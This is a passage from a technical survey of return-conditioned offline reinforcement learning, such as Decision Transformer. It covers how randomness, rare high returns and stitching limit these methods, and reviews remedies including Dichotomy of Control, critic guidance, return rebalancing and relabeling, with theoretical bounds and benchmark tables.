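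The Connect Four figure for return conditioning is doubtful. Paster and colleagues report 0.80 in their table but no more than 0.2 in their text, and a version with a plain network in place of the transformer scored 0.24. ESPER comes first with either figure, but if the lower one is right, return conditioning did worse than CQL on all three tasks, and ESPER's advantage in Connect Four is much larger than the table shows.

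A test with different amounts of data supports luck as the cause. With more data, ESPER's achieved return moved closer to its target, but the return-conditioned model did not improve. If the problem had been too few examples, both would have improved. The averages ESPER learned also matched the performance of the policies that collected the data, so its clusters seem to have sorted episodes by the player's ability.

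Yang and colleagues point out that ESPER does not account for random rewards. Its third network predicts only the next state, so if a reward is random and is not reflected in the state, the clusters can still depend on luck. They also object that two quite different behaviors may have the same average return. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and earn the same return either way, a model conditioned only on the average return may blend the two behaviors and steer into the obstacle.

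*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) raises a problem with the test loop. Training pairs each state with a cluster average, but at test time the program starts with the target and subtracts each reward the agent receives. After a lucky or unlucky start, the remaining target may be a number that training never paired with the current state.

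### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues' method drops the return as an input. They illustrate the problem with a choice between a guaranteed return of 10 and a 1 percent chance of 100. A model conditioned on 100 takes the gamble and earns 1 on average. In their view, a policy should maximize over its actions and average over the environment's response, which it doesn't control.

Dichotomy of Control replaces the return with a learned code $z$ that summarizes the future of the episode. The model predicts actions from the history and this code, under two constraints:

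$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1}; z \mid h_t, a_t) = 0.$$

Here $h_t$ is the history up to and including the current state, and MI is *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The code may contain information about the agent's later actions, but it must not help predict a reward or next state beyond what the history and action reveal. This constraint is close to the condition in Paster and colleagues' theorem, but it also covers the reward. In practice, another network estimates how much of this extra information the code contains, and training adds the estimate to the loss as a penalty.

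A code has no natural scale, so the user cannot ask for a high one. The method therefore also learns a generator that produces plausible codes from the starting state and a value function that estimates the average return for each code. At test time it generates many codes and gives the model the one with the highest estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the average return the model will achieve, provided that the constraints hold exactly, the networks have no errors and the data reflect the environment's true probabilities. As long as rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action, this guarantee also holds for policies without memory, unlike a guarantee of reaching a goal every time.

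The experiments covered three kinds of randomness, starting with Brandfonbrener and colleagues' second example, in which no target return produces a good policy. Trained on 1,000 recorded choices, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible score, while return conditioning and filtered behavior cloning still chose the two actions about equally often.

The second test was FrozenLake, a small grid world in which the agent tries to cross the ice and often slips sideways. Yang and colleagues varied both the chance of slipping and the share of random actions in the data. When 30 percent of the recorded actions were random, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. At 50 percent, Dichotomy of Control scored higher. At 70 percent, it still reached a reasonable score, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than behavior cloning. The harm from luck therefore depends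 on the data as well as the environment, because a model that confuses luck with skill still imitates good actions if nearly all the recorded actions are good.

Yang and colleagues also added noise to the actions of simulated robots. Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision Transformer there too, most clearly on harder tasks such as Humanoid, a simulated human body. A simpler alternative, which limits the total information in the code without distinguishing actions from luck, did well on some of these tasks. But it was sensitive to the strength of the limit and failed on Reacher with a standard setting.

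This method is more complex than return conditioning, which was attractive because it needs one network and one supervised loss. The method adds an encoder, a leak detector, a generator of codes and a value function. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not solve stitching, the problem of combining parts of different episodes.

### Critic-Guided Decision Transformer

Wang and colleagues keep the requested return as the model's input and change the loss instead. They first train a critic that predicts the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the return after each action. The model then minimizes

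$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \alpha\, w \left(\frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $\hat a$ the model's action and $R$ the return-to-go in the recorded episode. The first term is ordinary imitation. The second is large when the average return of the model's action is far from $R$. The weight $w$ can make falling short of $R$ count more than exceeding it, and $\alpha$, which sets the influence of the critic, rises steadily during training. The imitation term has to stay because the critic may overrate actions that are rare in the data.

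On the same two-action problem, with 10,000 recorded choices for each setting, this model also came close to the best possible score, while Decision Transformer and both kinds of behavior cloning did not. But the problem suits the method unusually well, because both actions have the same standard deviation. When the standard deviations differ, dividing by $\sigma$ makes the same shortfall count less for a volatile action than for a steady one.

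The formula does less well on the choice between a sure 10 and a 1 percent chance of 100, which Wang and colleagues also use to explain their approach. The gamble has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 10, so with $R = 100$ its scaled shortfall is about 10. The sure action misses by only 90, but its standard deviation is close to zero, so its scaled shortfall is enormous. Taken literally, the formula would then steer the model toward the gamble, while with $R = 10$ it would favor the sure action. The user may therefore still need a realistic target.

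On nine D4RL robot datasets, Wang and colleagues' method scored a total of 741.5, compared with 699.2 for their own run of Decision Transformer. Hopper's medium dataset accounts for 29 points of the 42-point gain. These tasks are deterministic, so the gain can't come from handling a random environment. The method also requires more tuning. Wang and colleagues tried several history lengths and targets for both models, but for their own model they also tuned how strongly the critic favors good data and how strongly the policy favors high expected returns.

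### Tests in random environments since 2024

An opponent's mistakes are another form of luck. If the recorded opponent played badly, a high return may be weak evidence of how an action would fare against a good opponent. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (2024) relabels each episode before training with the return that would follow if the opponent minimized it and the agent then played as well as possible. This works for a skilled opponent but can fail if the game is also random.

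Tang, Cheng and Kumar (2025), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling*, constructed a game that exposes the flaw. Two of the agent's three actions guarantee 8. Against the opponent's best reply, the third has a 90 percent chance of leading to a position worth 5 and a 10 percent chance of leading to one worth 15. Its average is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 15 = 6$, so the agent should choose one of the first two. A label that ignores the probabilities can make the third action look better because of the rare 15.

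Tang and colleagues therefore average over the random outcomes before finding the opponent's best reply. They trained their model, Decision Transformer and the earlier robust version on 100,000 episodes in which both sides moved at random, then tested each against an optimal opponent. Across five small games, their model had the highest average return and the least variation. Its labels come from three value estimates that it learns from one step to the next, much as a critic does. The last stage is still supervised imitation, but the method mostly separates good actions from lucky ones before that stage.

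Larger tests exist, though the most relevant one has no return-conditioned model in it. Luo, Pettet and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction*, compared several methods on Hopper and Walker with random disturbances. Their own method, L-MAP, plans a few actions at a time, samples several possible outcomes for each plan and averages them. Trajectory Transformer also plans with a sequence model, but it searches for a promising predicted sequence of states and actions. The table gives average scores for the two robots, with CQL for comparison:

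| Method | Original tasks | Tasks with random disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| L-MAP | 90.3 | 68.6 |
| CQL | 86.2 | 61.5 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 87.7 | 46.3 |

Trajectory Transformer, CQL and L-MAP score similarly on the original tasks. With disturbances, Trajectory Transformer is 15 points behind CQL and 22 behind L-MAP. This would be expected if Trajectory Transformer's search favors sequences that include good luck, but the methods differ in too many other ways to be sure. Designing a method for random environments doesn't guarantee a high score either, since a risk-averse planner built for them averaged only 48.7.

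Random events do not always noticeably hurt performance. *Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Dynamic Dispatching in Material Handling Systems* (2024) used Decision Transformers to direct the flow of goods in a system where the items leaving storage were random. When the training data came from good dispatching rules that always made the same choice in the same situation, the models moved more goods than those rules did. Random choices by the rules themselves seemed to hurt the models more, though the paper describes its evidence for this as anecdotal.

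## When high returns are rare in the data: what a low training loss guarantees

Return conditioning can fail even in a deterministic environment if few episodes in the data have the requested return. Those episodes barely affect the training loss, so a model can have a low loss without having learned how to achieve that return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues analyze this problem using *return coverage*, the probability $\alpha$ that the behavior policy achieves the target return from a given state. They prove two bounds that grow as $\alpha$ shrinks. The first limits how far a perfectly trained model's return can fall below the target, and the second limits how much further training error can lower it.

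### How far a perfectly trained model can miss its target

Suppose that an episode lasts $H$ steps and that each reward lies between 0 and 1, so no return exceeds $H$. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest probability, over all states and actions, that an action has something other than its usual result. In a deterministic environment $\epsilon$ is zero. If the return input $f$ starts at the target and falls by each reward, as in Decision Transformer's test loop, then

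$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

The left side is the target minus the achieved return, averaged over starting states. $\alpha$ is the coverage of the target at the start of the episode.

The proof multiplies the Bayes' rule formula for the model's action probabilities over all the steps of an episode. In a deterministic environment, almost all the factors cancel. An action sequence that earns the target return has its probability under the behavior policy, divided by $\alpha$, and every other sequence has probability zero. The perfectly trained model therefore behaves as if it picked a recorded episode with exactly the target return and replayed it.

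Randomness hurts performance in two ways. An unusual result can occur at each of the $H$ steps and lower the return by up to $H$ points, which explains the factor $\epsilon H^2$. Some recorded episodes also reached the target return only by a fluke. If flukes occur in a fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes and the target in a fraction $\alpha$, flukes can make up a fraction $\epsilon/\alpha$ of the examples the model imitates, so luck can distort the results more when the target is rare.

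With $H = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is $0.01 \times 12 \times 100 = 12$. The largest possible return is 10, so this guarantees nothing. To guarantee a gap of at most 1, $\epsilon$ would have to be below 1 in 1,200. Many D4RL robot episodes last 1,000 steps, and at that length the bound exceeds the largest possible return when $\epsilon$ is above 1 in 12,000.

These are worst cases, and most mistakes lose far less than a whole episode's reward. But Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that in general the bound cannot be tightened by more than a constant factor. In a task with one step and one action, which earns 1 with probability $\epsilon$ and 0 otherwise, a model given a target return of 1 falls short by $1 - \epsilon$ on average, and the bound is $1 + 2\epsilon$.

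Two corollaries compare the model with the best possible policy. The first shows that, with a suitable target, the gap is at most $\epsilon(1/\alpha + 3)H^2$. The second is the earlier guarantee for deterministic environments, which only needs coverage above zero. Because it assumes unlimited data, one episode in a trillion with the best achievable return would be enough.

### From training loss to achieved return

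The other bound covers a trained model $\hat\pi$ that differs from the perfect one. It uses the excess loss $L_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the amount by which the trained model's average cross-entropy exceeds the perfect model's:

$$J(\pi_f) - J(\hat\pi_f) \le \frac{C}{\alpha}\,H^2\sqrt{2L_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

$C$ is the largest ratio between how often the perfect model visits a state and how often the behavior policy visited it. The coverage $\alpha$ must now hold in every state, for whatever return input the model receives there. This result formally links training to evaluation by guaranteeing that the score approaches the perfect model's score as the excess loss approaches zero.

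Each factor corresponds to a difference between what the loss measures and what the score depends on:

1. A wrong action can put the agent in the wrong states for the rest of the episode. Errors at $H$ steps, each costing up to $H$ points, give $H^2$.
2. The model visits different states from the behavior policy. This gives $C$.
3. The user requests only one of the returns in the data. This gives $1/\alpha$.
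4. The loss measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the score depends on how much probability the model moves to other actions. Pinsker's inequality bounds that probability by the square root of half the divergence.

The third difference can hide a serious error. Suppose one episode in 1,000 earned the target return and that, for this return, the model gives the right action a probability of 0.5 instead of 1. Its excess loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on those episodes but only 0.0007 averaged over all the data. The error would barely show on a training curve, although the model makes the wrong choice half the time when the user requests that return.

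With $H = 10$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $C = 1$, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 only if the excess loss is no more than $5 \times 10^{-7}$ nats. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms.) In the earlier example with actions A and B, behavior cloning had an excess loss of 0.50 nats, a million times as much.

This too is a worst case, and the bound is looser than necessary. Applying Pinsker's inequality after accounting for $C$ and $\alpha$, instead of before, replaces $C/\alpha$ with its square root. The required loss is then still only $5 \times 10^{-6}$ nats. It would also be hard to check whether a model had reached it, because a training curve shows the total loss and nobody knows exactly how much of that comes from the randomness of the recorded actions.

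Russo gives a more encouraging bound for models conditioned on success. If $\rho$ is the success rate and $\pi_+$ the perfectly trained model, then

$$|\rho(\hat\pi) - \rho(\pi_+)| \le \sqrt{M\Delta/2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the excess loss summed over an episode and averaged over successful episodes only. $M$ is 1 in a deterministic environment and can be larger when luck contributed to the successful episodes. With $M = 1$, an excess loss of 0.02 nats per episode guarantees a success rate within 10 percentage points of the perfect model's.

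The factor $1/\alpha$ is gone because failed episodes no longer dilute the loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' bound for filtered behavior cloning lacks it for the same reason. Rarity is still a problem, because if one episode in 1,000 succeeds, the model has to reach the low loss with a thousandth of the data.

### Why the guarantee improves slowly with more data

With $N$ recorded episodes, the average loss on the data can differ from the true average by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$. The bound on the score takes the square root of the loss, so the guaranteed gap shrinks only like $1/N^{1/4}$. Halving this gap takes 16 times as much data, and reducing it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as much. If the network cannot represent the perfect model, part of the gap remains no matter how much data there is.

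This slow rate may come from the proof rather than the method. Brandfonbrener and colleagues leave open whether it is the best possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, obtained the same rate for a modified method and suspect that it reflects a limitation of their analysis. Value-based methods have no clear advantage in rate. Brandfonbrener and colleagues cite a square-root rate for a version of one such method that no one can compute efficiently, and a fifth-root rate for a practical version. The clearer disadvantage of return conditioning is the factor $1/\alpha$, which can grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

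### Requests for more that make the first choice worse

Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this exponential growth with a deterministic task in which the agent first chooses between two branches. On the good branch, the rewarding action gives a reward of 1 every time, but the behavior policy takes it only 10 percent of the time. On the bad branch, the rewarding action gives a reward of 0.5, and the behavior policy takes it half the time. Any other action ends the run of rewards.

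To earn $k$ on the good branch, the behavior policy has to take $k$ rewarding actions in a row, which has a probability proportional to $0.1^k$. On the bad branch it needs $2k$ of them, with a probability proportional to $0.5^{2k} = 0.25^k$. The behavior policy chooses each branch half the time, so a model with a target of 3 picks the good branch with probability

$$\frac{0.1^3}{0.1^3 + 0.25^3} = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.015625} \approx 0.06.$$

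Higher targets make the first choice worse until they exceed everything that the bad branch can pay. For an episode of 20 steps, that limit is 10:

| Target | Probability of the good branch |
|---|---|
| none (behavior cloning) | 50% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 5 | 1% |
| more than 10 | 100% |

Returns above 10 would almost never appear in the data. To get one, the behavior policy would have to choose an action with a 10 percent probability more than ten times in a row, which happens in fewer than one in 10 billion episodes. Every two steps added to the episode make the necessary returns another ten times rarer.

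Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that any target that improves on the behavior policy needs exponentially many episodes. This holds for the model's first choice of branch, but it seems too strong for the model's score. The task is deterministic, so a perfectly trained model with a target of 3 earns 3 on either branch, while the behavior policy averages less than 1. The model achieves the return the user requested, but it fails in a different sense because it usually takes the branch where much higher returns are impossible.

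The user could not easily find a better target in the data. In a million episodes of 100 steps each, the highest return would probably be 9 or 10, from the bad branch. The best episode on the good branch would have a return of about 5 or 6, although returns close to 100 are possible there.

A critic can avoid this problem because it learns from single steps, so no episode has to contain a long run of rewarding actions. About 50,000 of the million episodes would contain the rewarding action on the good branch, which is plenty for the critic to learn that the action gives a reward of 1 and that the agent can repeat it.

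Critics have a weakness too. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, constructed tasks in which the best policy is simple but the rewards vary irregularly from state to state. During training, a critic's network must be able to represent every intermediate estimate, including that irregular pattern, and the number of neurons it needs grows in proportion to the number of states. A return-conditioned network needs only a fixed number if the data contain expert episodes, so good return coverage can make return conditioning the easier method.

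For data without such episodes, Zhou and colleagues train a model of the environment and a copy of the behavior policy, then use them to simulate more episodes. This can help when high returns are moderately rare, because simulated episodes are easy to generate. But an accurate copy of the behavior policy earns high returns as rarely as the original, and 10 billion simulated episodes would still be too many for most purposes.

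### The same recordings with three reward functions

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tested the effect of return coverage with neural networks. A point moves around a plane with a goal region in the center, and the behavior policy is a random walk that drifts toward the top right. They recorded 100 episodes of 400 steps and scored them with three reward functions:

- **Ring of fire:** 1 in the goal region, −1 in a ring around it and 0 elsewhere.
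- **Sparse:** 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere.
- **Dense:** 1 in the goal region, with a reward that gradually decreases with distance outside it.

The ring has a larger area than the goal, so a random walk that reaches the goal probably spends more time in the ring and ends with a negative return. An episode that never comes near the goal gets 0. The data may therefore contain no positive returns, and the episodes with the highest returns may be those that stayed away from the goal.

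Neither Decision Transformer nor Emmons and colleagues' plain network learned to earn a positive return with the ring of fire. Both still had difficulty with the sparse reward, although any positive return now identifies an episode that reached the goal. Both performed well with the dense reward, because the return shows how close an episode came to the goal even when it missed. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a value-based method, did even better.

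Unsuitable targets probably don't explain the failures, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six targets for Decision Transformer, from 0 to 300, and three for the plain network, and reported the best result for each. The recorded movements did not depend on the reward function, so they were presumably about equally hard to predict in all three cases. The training loss would therefore have shown little sign of the difference in scores.

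A dataset can also cover high returns well but states poorly. In one D4RL task, a simulated hand manipulates a pen, and the human demonstrations consist of only 25 episodes, most of them good. Return conditioning did well on this data, while a simple value-based method was highly unstable. With 5,000 expert episodes, the performance of value-based methods recovered.

### Giving rare returns more weight

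Making high-return episodes count for more during training can improve return coverage. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning via Data Rebalancing* (2022) proposed rebalancing the data by return for offline methods in general. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rebalancing Return Coverage for Conditional Sequence Modeling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to Decision Transformer and connected it to the theory.

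Bai and colleagues add a penalty for deviating from an expert policy on expert episodes. They prove that, for a common type of continuous policy, this has the same effect as multiplying the loss on those episodes by a constant. If expert episodes make up 1 percent of the data and count ten times as much as the others, their share of the total weight rises to about 9 percent.

If the weight depends only on the return, it does not change what a perfectly trained model does. All episodes with the same return get the same weight, so the frequency of each action among them stays the same. The weight changes only how much each error adds to the average loss, so that errors at high returns add more. Rebalancing therefore can't correct for luck, and it does not add examples. Giving five expert episodes ten times the weight still leaves only five episodes to learn from, and the two-branch task would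 have no episodes with returns above 10 to reweight.

Bai and colleagues extend the earlier theory by distinguishing the coverage $\alpha^*$ of the best achievable return from the coverage $\alpha$ of the returns that the model receives as input. They bound the gap to the best policy by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha^*} + 3\right)H^2\epsilon + \left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\alpha^*}\right)H^2K,$$

where $K$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $H = 10$ and both coverages at 0.1, the last term is $2{,}000K$, so the bound is informative only if $K$ is below 0.005. It supports the idea that both kinds of coverage help, but not a prediction of how much.

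Their experiments separate the effect of rebalancing from that of adding a critic to the training loss. The table gives normalized scores:

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 84.2 | 109.5 | 108.2 | 100.6 |
| With duplicated expert episodes | 90.3 | 112.1 | 108.8 | 103.7 |
| With the expert penalty | 90.5 | 111.9 | 109.7 | 104.0 |
| With a critic | 91.2 | 112.3 | 113.2 | 105.6 |
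| With the expert penalty and a critic | 94.9 | 113.8 | 118.7 | 109.1 |

Rebalancing alone adds 3.4 points, most of them on HalfCheetah. Simple duplication does nearly as well as the penalty, as the proof would suggest. Rebalancing may not account for all of this modest gain, because both rebalanced versions without a critic also sample actions from a learned distribution, while the original Decision Transformer does not. These datasets were also an easy test. Decision Transformer already averaged above expert level on them, so expert episodes were presumably not very rare.

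The full method averaged about 91 across the nine standard D4RL robot datasets. An earlier Decision Transformer with a critic averaged 89.4, and Decision Transformer itself averaged 76.2, so most of the improvement over Decision Transformer seems to come from the critic.

The difference was larger in a set of maze tasks. Bai and colleagues trained both critic-based methods on four reduced datasets for each of three mazes, and the rebalanced method scored higher in 11 of the 12 comparisons. It led by about 30 points on average, compared with 24 on the full data. This is consistent with rebalancing helping most when good episodes are scarce, but the two leads are too similar to confirm it.

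Coverage is a greater problem when the user makes two requests at once. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models meant to earn a high return while keeping a separate safety cost low. Episodes that do both can be rare even if high-return episodes and low-cost episodes are each common. The method weights episodes by reward and cost together, and uses a critic and an adjustable penalty on the cost. It improved the trade-off between return and cost on a standard set of safety tasks.

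### Letting the data choose the target

Liu and colleagues leave the policy's training unchanged and replace the target. At each step, they give the model the highest return-to-go in the data from the current state, instead of starting from a fixed number and subtracting each reward, so the user no longer has to know what return is achievable. They prove that, in a deterministic environment, a perfectly trained model with this rule does at least as well as it would with any ordinary target found in the data.

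The method still needs return coverage. The guarantee for a model trained on limited data contains a factor $1/\tilde c$, where $\tilde c$ is the smallest probability, across relevant states, of the best return-to-go. The method would also fail to solve the two-branch task with a million episodes, because the highest recorded return from the start comes from the bad branch.

When there are too many states to look up the highest return in each, a second network has to estimate it. One option is *quantile regression*, which estimates the return that a chosen share of episodes stay below. If the best return occurs in 10 percent of episodes, the 85th percentile is below it, while any percentile above the 90th equals it. Liu and colleagues saw this pattern in a navigation task, where the 95th percentile worked and the 85th failed when 10 percent of episodes reached the goal. When only 1 percent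 did, the method needed the 99th percentile.

*Expectile regression*, which some earlier methods use instead, computes an asymmetrically weighted average and can produce a return that no episode had. In the example with actions A and B, at level 0.99, the expectile is about 2.92, while the quantile is 3, the return of action B. The training loss does not determine how the model behaves when conditioned on a return of 2.92.

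Liu and colleagues tested both options on the nine D4RL robot datasets, with Emmons and colleagues' plain network as the policy. They set the fixed targets at 70, 90 and 110 percent of the distance from a random policy's return to an expert's:

| Return input | Total score |
|---|---|
| Fixed target, 70% | 490.6 |
| Fixed target, 90% | 523.7 |
| Fixed target, 110% | 502.7 |
| Best of the three fixed targets for each dataset | 587.2 |
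| Learned target, expectile | 587.6 |
| Learned target, quantile | 601.9 |

The learned targets beat each fixed target by a wide margin. Choosing the best of the three fixed targets for each dataset removes most of this advantage, with a total of 587.2, but it requires test runs. The method's main benefit is therefore that it finds a good target without those runs. The policy's training loss is the same in every row.

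Someone still has to set the quantile level, so some choice of target remains. The quantile version scored 558.8 at level 0.9 and 623.3 at 0.999, and the best level depends on how rare good episodes are. The gain is also smaller for Decision Transformer, whose total rose from 672.6 to about 688. Adding a critic raised the total to about 765, so the critic again made the larger difference.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can perform arbitrarily badly in a random environment, where the highest recorded return may be due to luck. For deterministic environments, they propose an extension that works backward through the recorded episodes and raises a return-to-go whenever another episode did better from the next state. After $H - 1$ passes, a perfectly trained model finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, even if no single episode followed it throughout.

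## When the best behavior is spread over several episodes: stitching

A return-to-go is the total reward that followed a step in one episode, which may be much lower than what was possible from there. If an agent makes a good first move and then blunders, the good move is labeled with the low return that the blunder caused. A user who requests a high return is then unlikely to get that move, even if another episode contains a good way to continue from it. *Stitching* means combining the good parts of such episodes. It raises the evaluation score, which depends only on the reward the model collects, but no term of the training loss involves more than one episode.

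### A path that no episode completed

Brandfonbrener and colleagues use a deterministic task with three states and two steps to show the problem. At $s_2$, a good action earns a reward of 1 and a bad action earns 0. Some recorded episodes start at $s_0$, where the behavior policy chooses with equal probability between moving to $s_2$ and an action that leads nowhere useful. Whenever these episodes reach $s_2$, they end with the bad action. The remaining episodes start at $s_1$, move to $s_2$ and end with the good action.

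In the test, the agent starts at $s_0$. The best path is to move to $s_2$ and take the good action there. The data contain both halves of this path, but every episode from $s_0$ returned 0. The table shows what a perfectly trained model earns if it receives only the current state and a return:

| Return input at $s_0$ | Return input at $s_2$ | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | anything from 0 to 1 |
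| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two rows use ordinary targets, which stay the same because no reward arrives before $s_2$. A target of 0 leads to the bad action. With a target of 1, the loss does not determine the first choice, since no episode from $s_0$ returned 1. In the third row, the return input rises halfway through the episode, which the usual subtraction rule does not allow. The model then takes the good action whenever it reaches $s_2$, but it gets there only half the time.

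Liu and colleagues' rule, which uses the highest recorded return from each state, produces the third row. It improves the second choice but not the first, because both first actions have the same label. Their backward relabeling would raise the label of the move to $s_2$ from 0 to 1, and a model trained on the new labels would complete the path every time. A critic finds the path similarly, by learning from the episodes that start at $s_1$ that $s_2$ is worth 1 and then giving the same value to the move that leads there.

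Decision Transformer has an additional problem because its input includes the history. In every recorded episode that went from $s_0$ to $s_2$, the bad action came next. Even if the return input rises to 1 at $s_2$, the model has no example of the good action after that history.

### Two tests with a moving point

A neural network might still respond sensibly to a return that no episode from the starting state achieved. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested this in their point-mass environment, with a reward only in the goal region and a wall that limits the routes to it. In their *stitch-easy* dataset, some episodes start where the test starts and move upward, and others start on the left and move to the goal. An agent can succeed by moving upward until it reaches states that the episodes from the left passed through. The *stitch-hard* dataset adds episodes that start where the test starts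 but move right.

On stitch-easy, Emmons and colleagues' plain network scored almost as high as the value-based methods and higher than filtered behavior cloning. On stitch-hard, it failed, doing no better than filtered cloning. The return input therefore doesn't seem to explain the first result. In stitch-easy, every episode from the test's starting region moves upward, so a network that falls back on common behavior goes the right way. It then reaches states where a high return identifies the route to the goal. In stitch-hard, the most common behavior at the start is to move right, and falling back on it leads the agent away from those states.

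Decision Transformer failed on both datasets. All the stitch-easy episodes that began in the starting region continued to the top of the environment, and the model reproduced them. Conditioning on history, which helped in the Atari games, hurt here because it kept the model following the kind of episode it had started. TD3+BC, a value-based method that combines a critic with an imitation term, also struggled on stitch-hard. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suspect that unstable training and the imitation term were the causes.

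Liu and colleagues' learned targets succeeded on a navigation task with the same two kinds of episode as stitch-easy. This result shows that a suitable target can help, but not that it can overcome misleading common behavior.

### AntMaze

AntMaze, a set of D4RL tasks, tests stitching on a larger scale. A simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze, and its only reward is 1 for reaching the goal. *Planning Transformer* (2024) explains that the "play" datasets use hand-picked starting points and goals, while the "diverse" datasets use random ones. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), the paper that introduced IQL, reports that the data for the medium and large mazes contain few or no near-optimal episodes. It gives the following scores, which are percentages of successful attempts:

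| Maze and data | Behavior cloning | Cloning of the top 10% | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 54.6 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 74.0 | 87.5 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 45.6 | 50.2 | 53.0 | 84.0 | 62.2 |
| Medium, play | 0.0 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 61.2 | 71.2 |
| Medium, diverse | 0.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 53.7 | 70.0 |
| Large, play | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 39.6 |
| Large, diverse | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 14.9 | 47.5 |

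Decision Transformer never reached the goal in the medium and large mazes. On the nine standard robot datasets, the same paper gives it a total of 672.6, close to 698.5 for CQL and 692.4 for IQL, so its failure is specific to the mazes. (The paper also confirms that Chen and colleagues took their 2021 CQL scores from an older version of the robot datasets, which generally produces lower scores.)

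Stitching is not the only difficulty in these mazes. *QHyer* (2026) points out that all failed episodes have the same return, so the labels do not distinguish a near miss from an episode that went nowhere. Return coverage is also poor. Maze2D, a simpler set of navigation tasks, helps separate these causes because one version bases rewards on distance to the goal. Bhargava and colleagues report that Decision Transformer scored 6.7 with a reward only at the goal and 27.9 with the distance-based reward, while CQL scored 19.9 and 49.6. More informative returns raised Decision Transformer's score, but it remained below CQL's.

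A better target helps little in the larger mazes. Liu and colleagues' learned targets raised Decision Transformer's scores in the U-shaped maze by about 10 points, but the model still succeeded in less than 4 percent of attempts in the medium maze. When they also added a critic, the success rate on the medium maze's diverse data rose to about 50 percent.

The kind of critic also makes a large difference. Onestep RL estimates the returns of the behavior policy and improves on it only once. Its scores in the medium and large mazes were 0.3 or lower, and TD3+BC's were 10.6 or lower. The IQL paper illustrates Onestep RL's weakness with a small maze in which 99 of the 100 recorded episodes consist of random actions. Random actions rarely reach the goal from far away, so the estimated returns shrink quickly with distance from the goal. IQL bases its estimates on the best recorded actions at each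 following state, so the value of the goal carries back to the start.

Return-conditioned models share Onestep RL's limitation. Their labels reflect how the behavior policy continued after an action, although the new policy could continue better.

### New paths on a small graph

In a 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues found some stitching when they tested a transformer on finding the shortest path to a goal on a 20-node graph. Each step before the goal subtracted one point from the return, so the shortest path had the highest return. They trained the transformer on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps each. It generated paths almost as short as the shortest possible, and 15.8 percent of its paths did not appear in any of the training walks.

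This model chose its own return inputs. At every node, it predicted how likely each return was, and the program multiplied the probability of needing $k$ more steps by

$$(T + 1 - k)^{10},$$

where $T = 10$ is the maximum length of a path. A path of two steps gets a weight of $9^{10}$ and a path of four steps $7^{10}$, which makes the shorter one about 12 times as probable relative to the original prediction. The program drew a return from the adjusted probabilities, and the model predicted an action for it. It then repeated the process at the next node, so the model could switch to a better continuation whenever it predicted one. In the three-state example, this procedure could raise the return input from 0 to 1 at $s_2$, as long as the history did not lead the model to rule out a return of 1.

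Random walks also suit stitching unusually well. The next step of a random walk does not depend on how the walk reached the current node, so the history does not interfere with stitching. In stitch-easy, by contrast, the history reveals which kind of episode the agent is in. The graph was also small enough that the walks provided hundreds of examples per node on average.

The 15.8 percent is therefore evidence that a supervised model can combine episodes under favorable conditions, but it does not measure how much the new combinations shortened the paths. The other 84.2 percent of the paths already existed as parts of recorded walks. Chen and colleagues write that, for simplicity, they did not adjust the returns this way in their other experiments. Their benchmark models used a fixed target minus the rewards received. With such targets, a perfectly trained model in a deterministic task cannot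 beat the best recorded episode.

### Relabeling returns with a critic

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2023), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, change the returns in the training data. They first train a critic with CQL, then work backward through each episode and compute new returns-to-go:

$$R_t = r_t + \max\big(R_{t+1},\ \hat V(s_{t+1})\big).$$

$\hat V(s_{t+1})$ is the critic's estimate of the return from the next state. If it is higher than the return the episode went on to earn, it replaces that return. The method then trains an ordinary Decision Transformer on the new labels. It relies on CQL's tendency to underestimate returns, because an estimate that is too low usually leaves the original label in place, while one that is too high would set the label to a return that the agent can't get.

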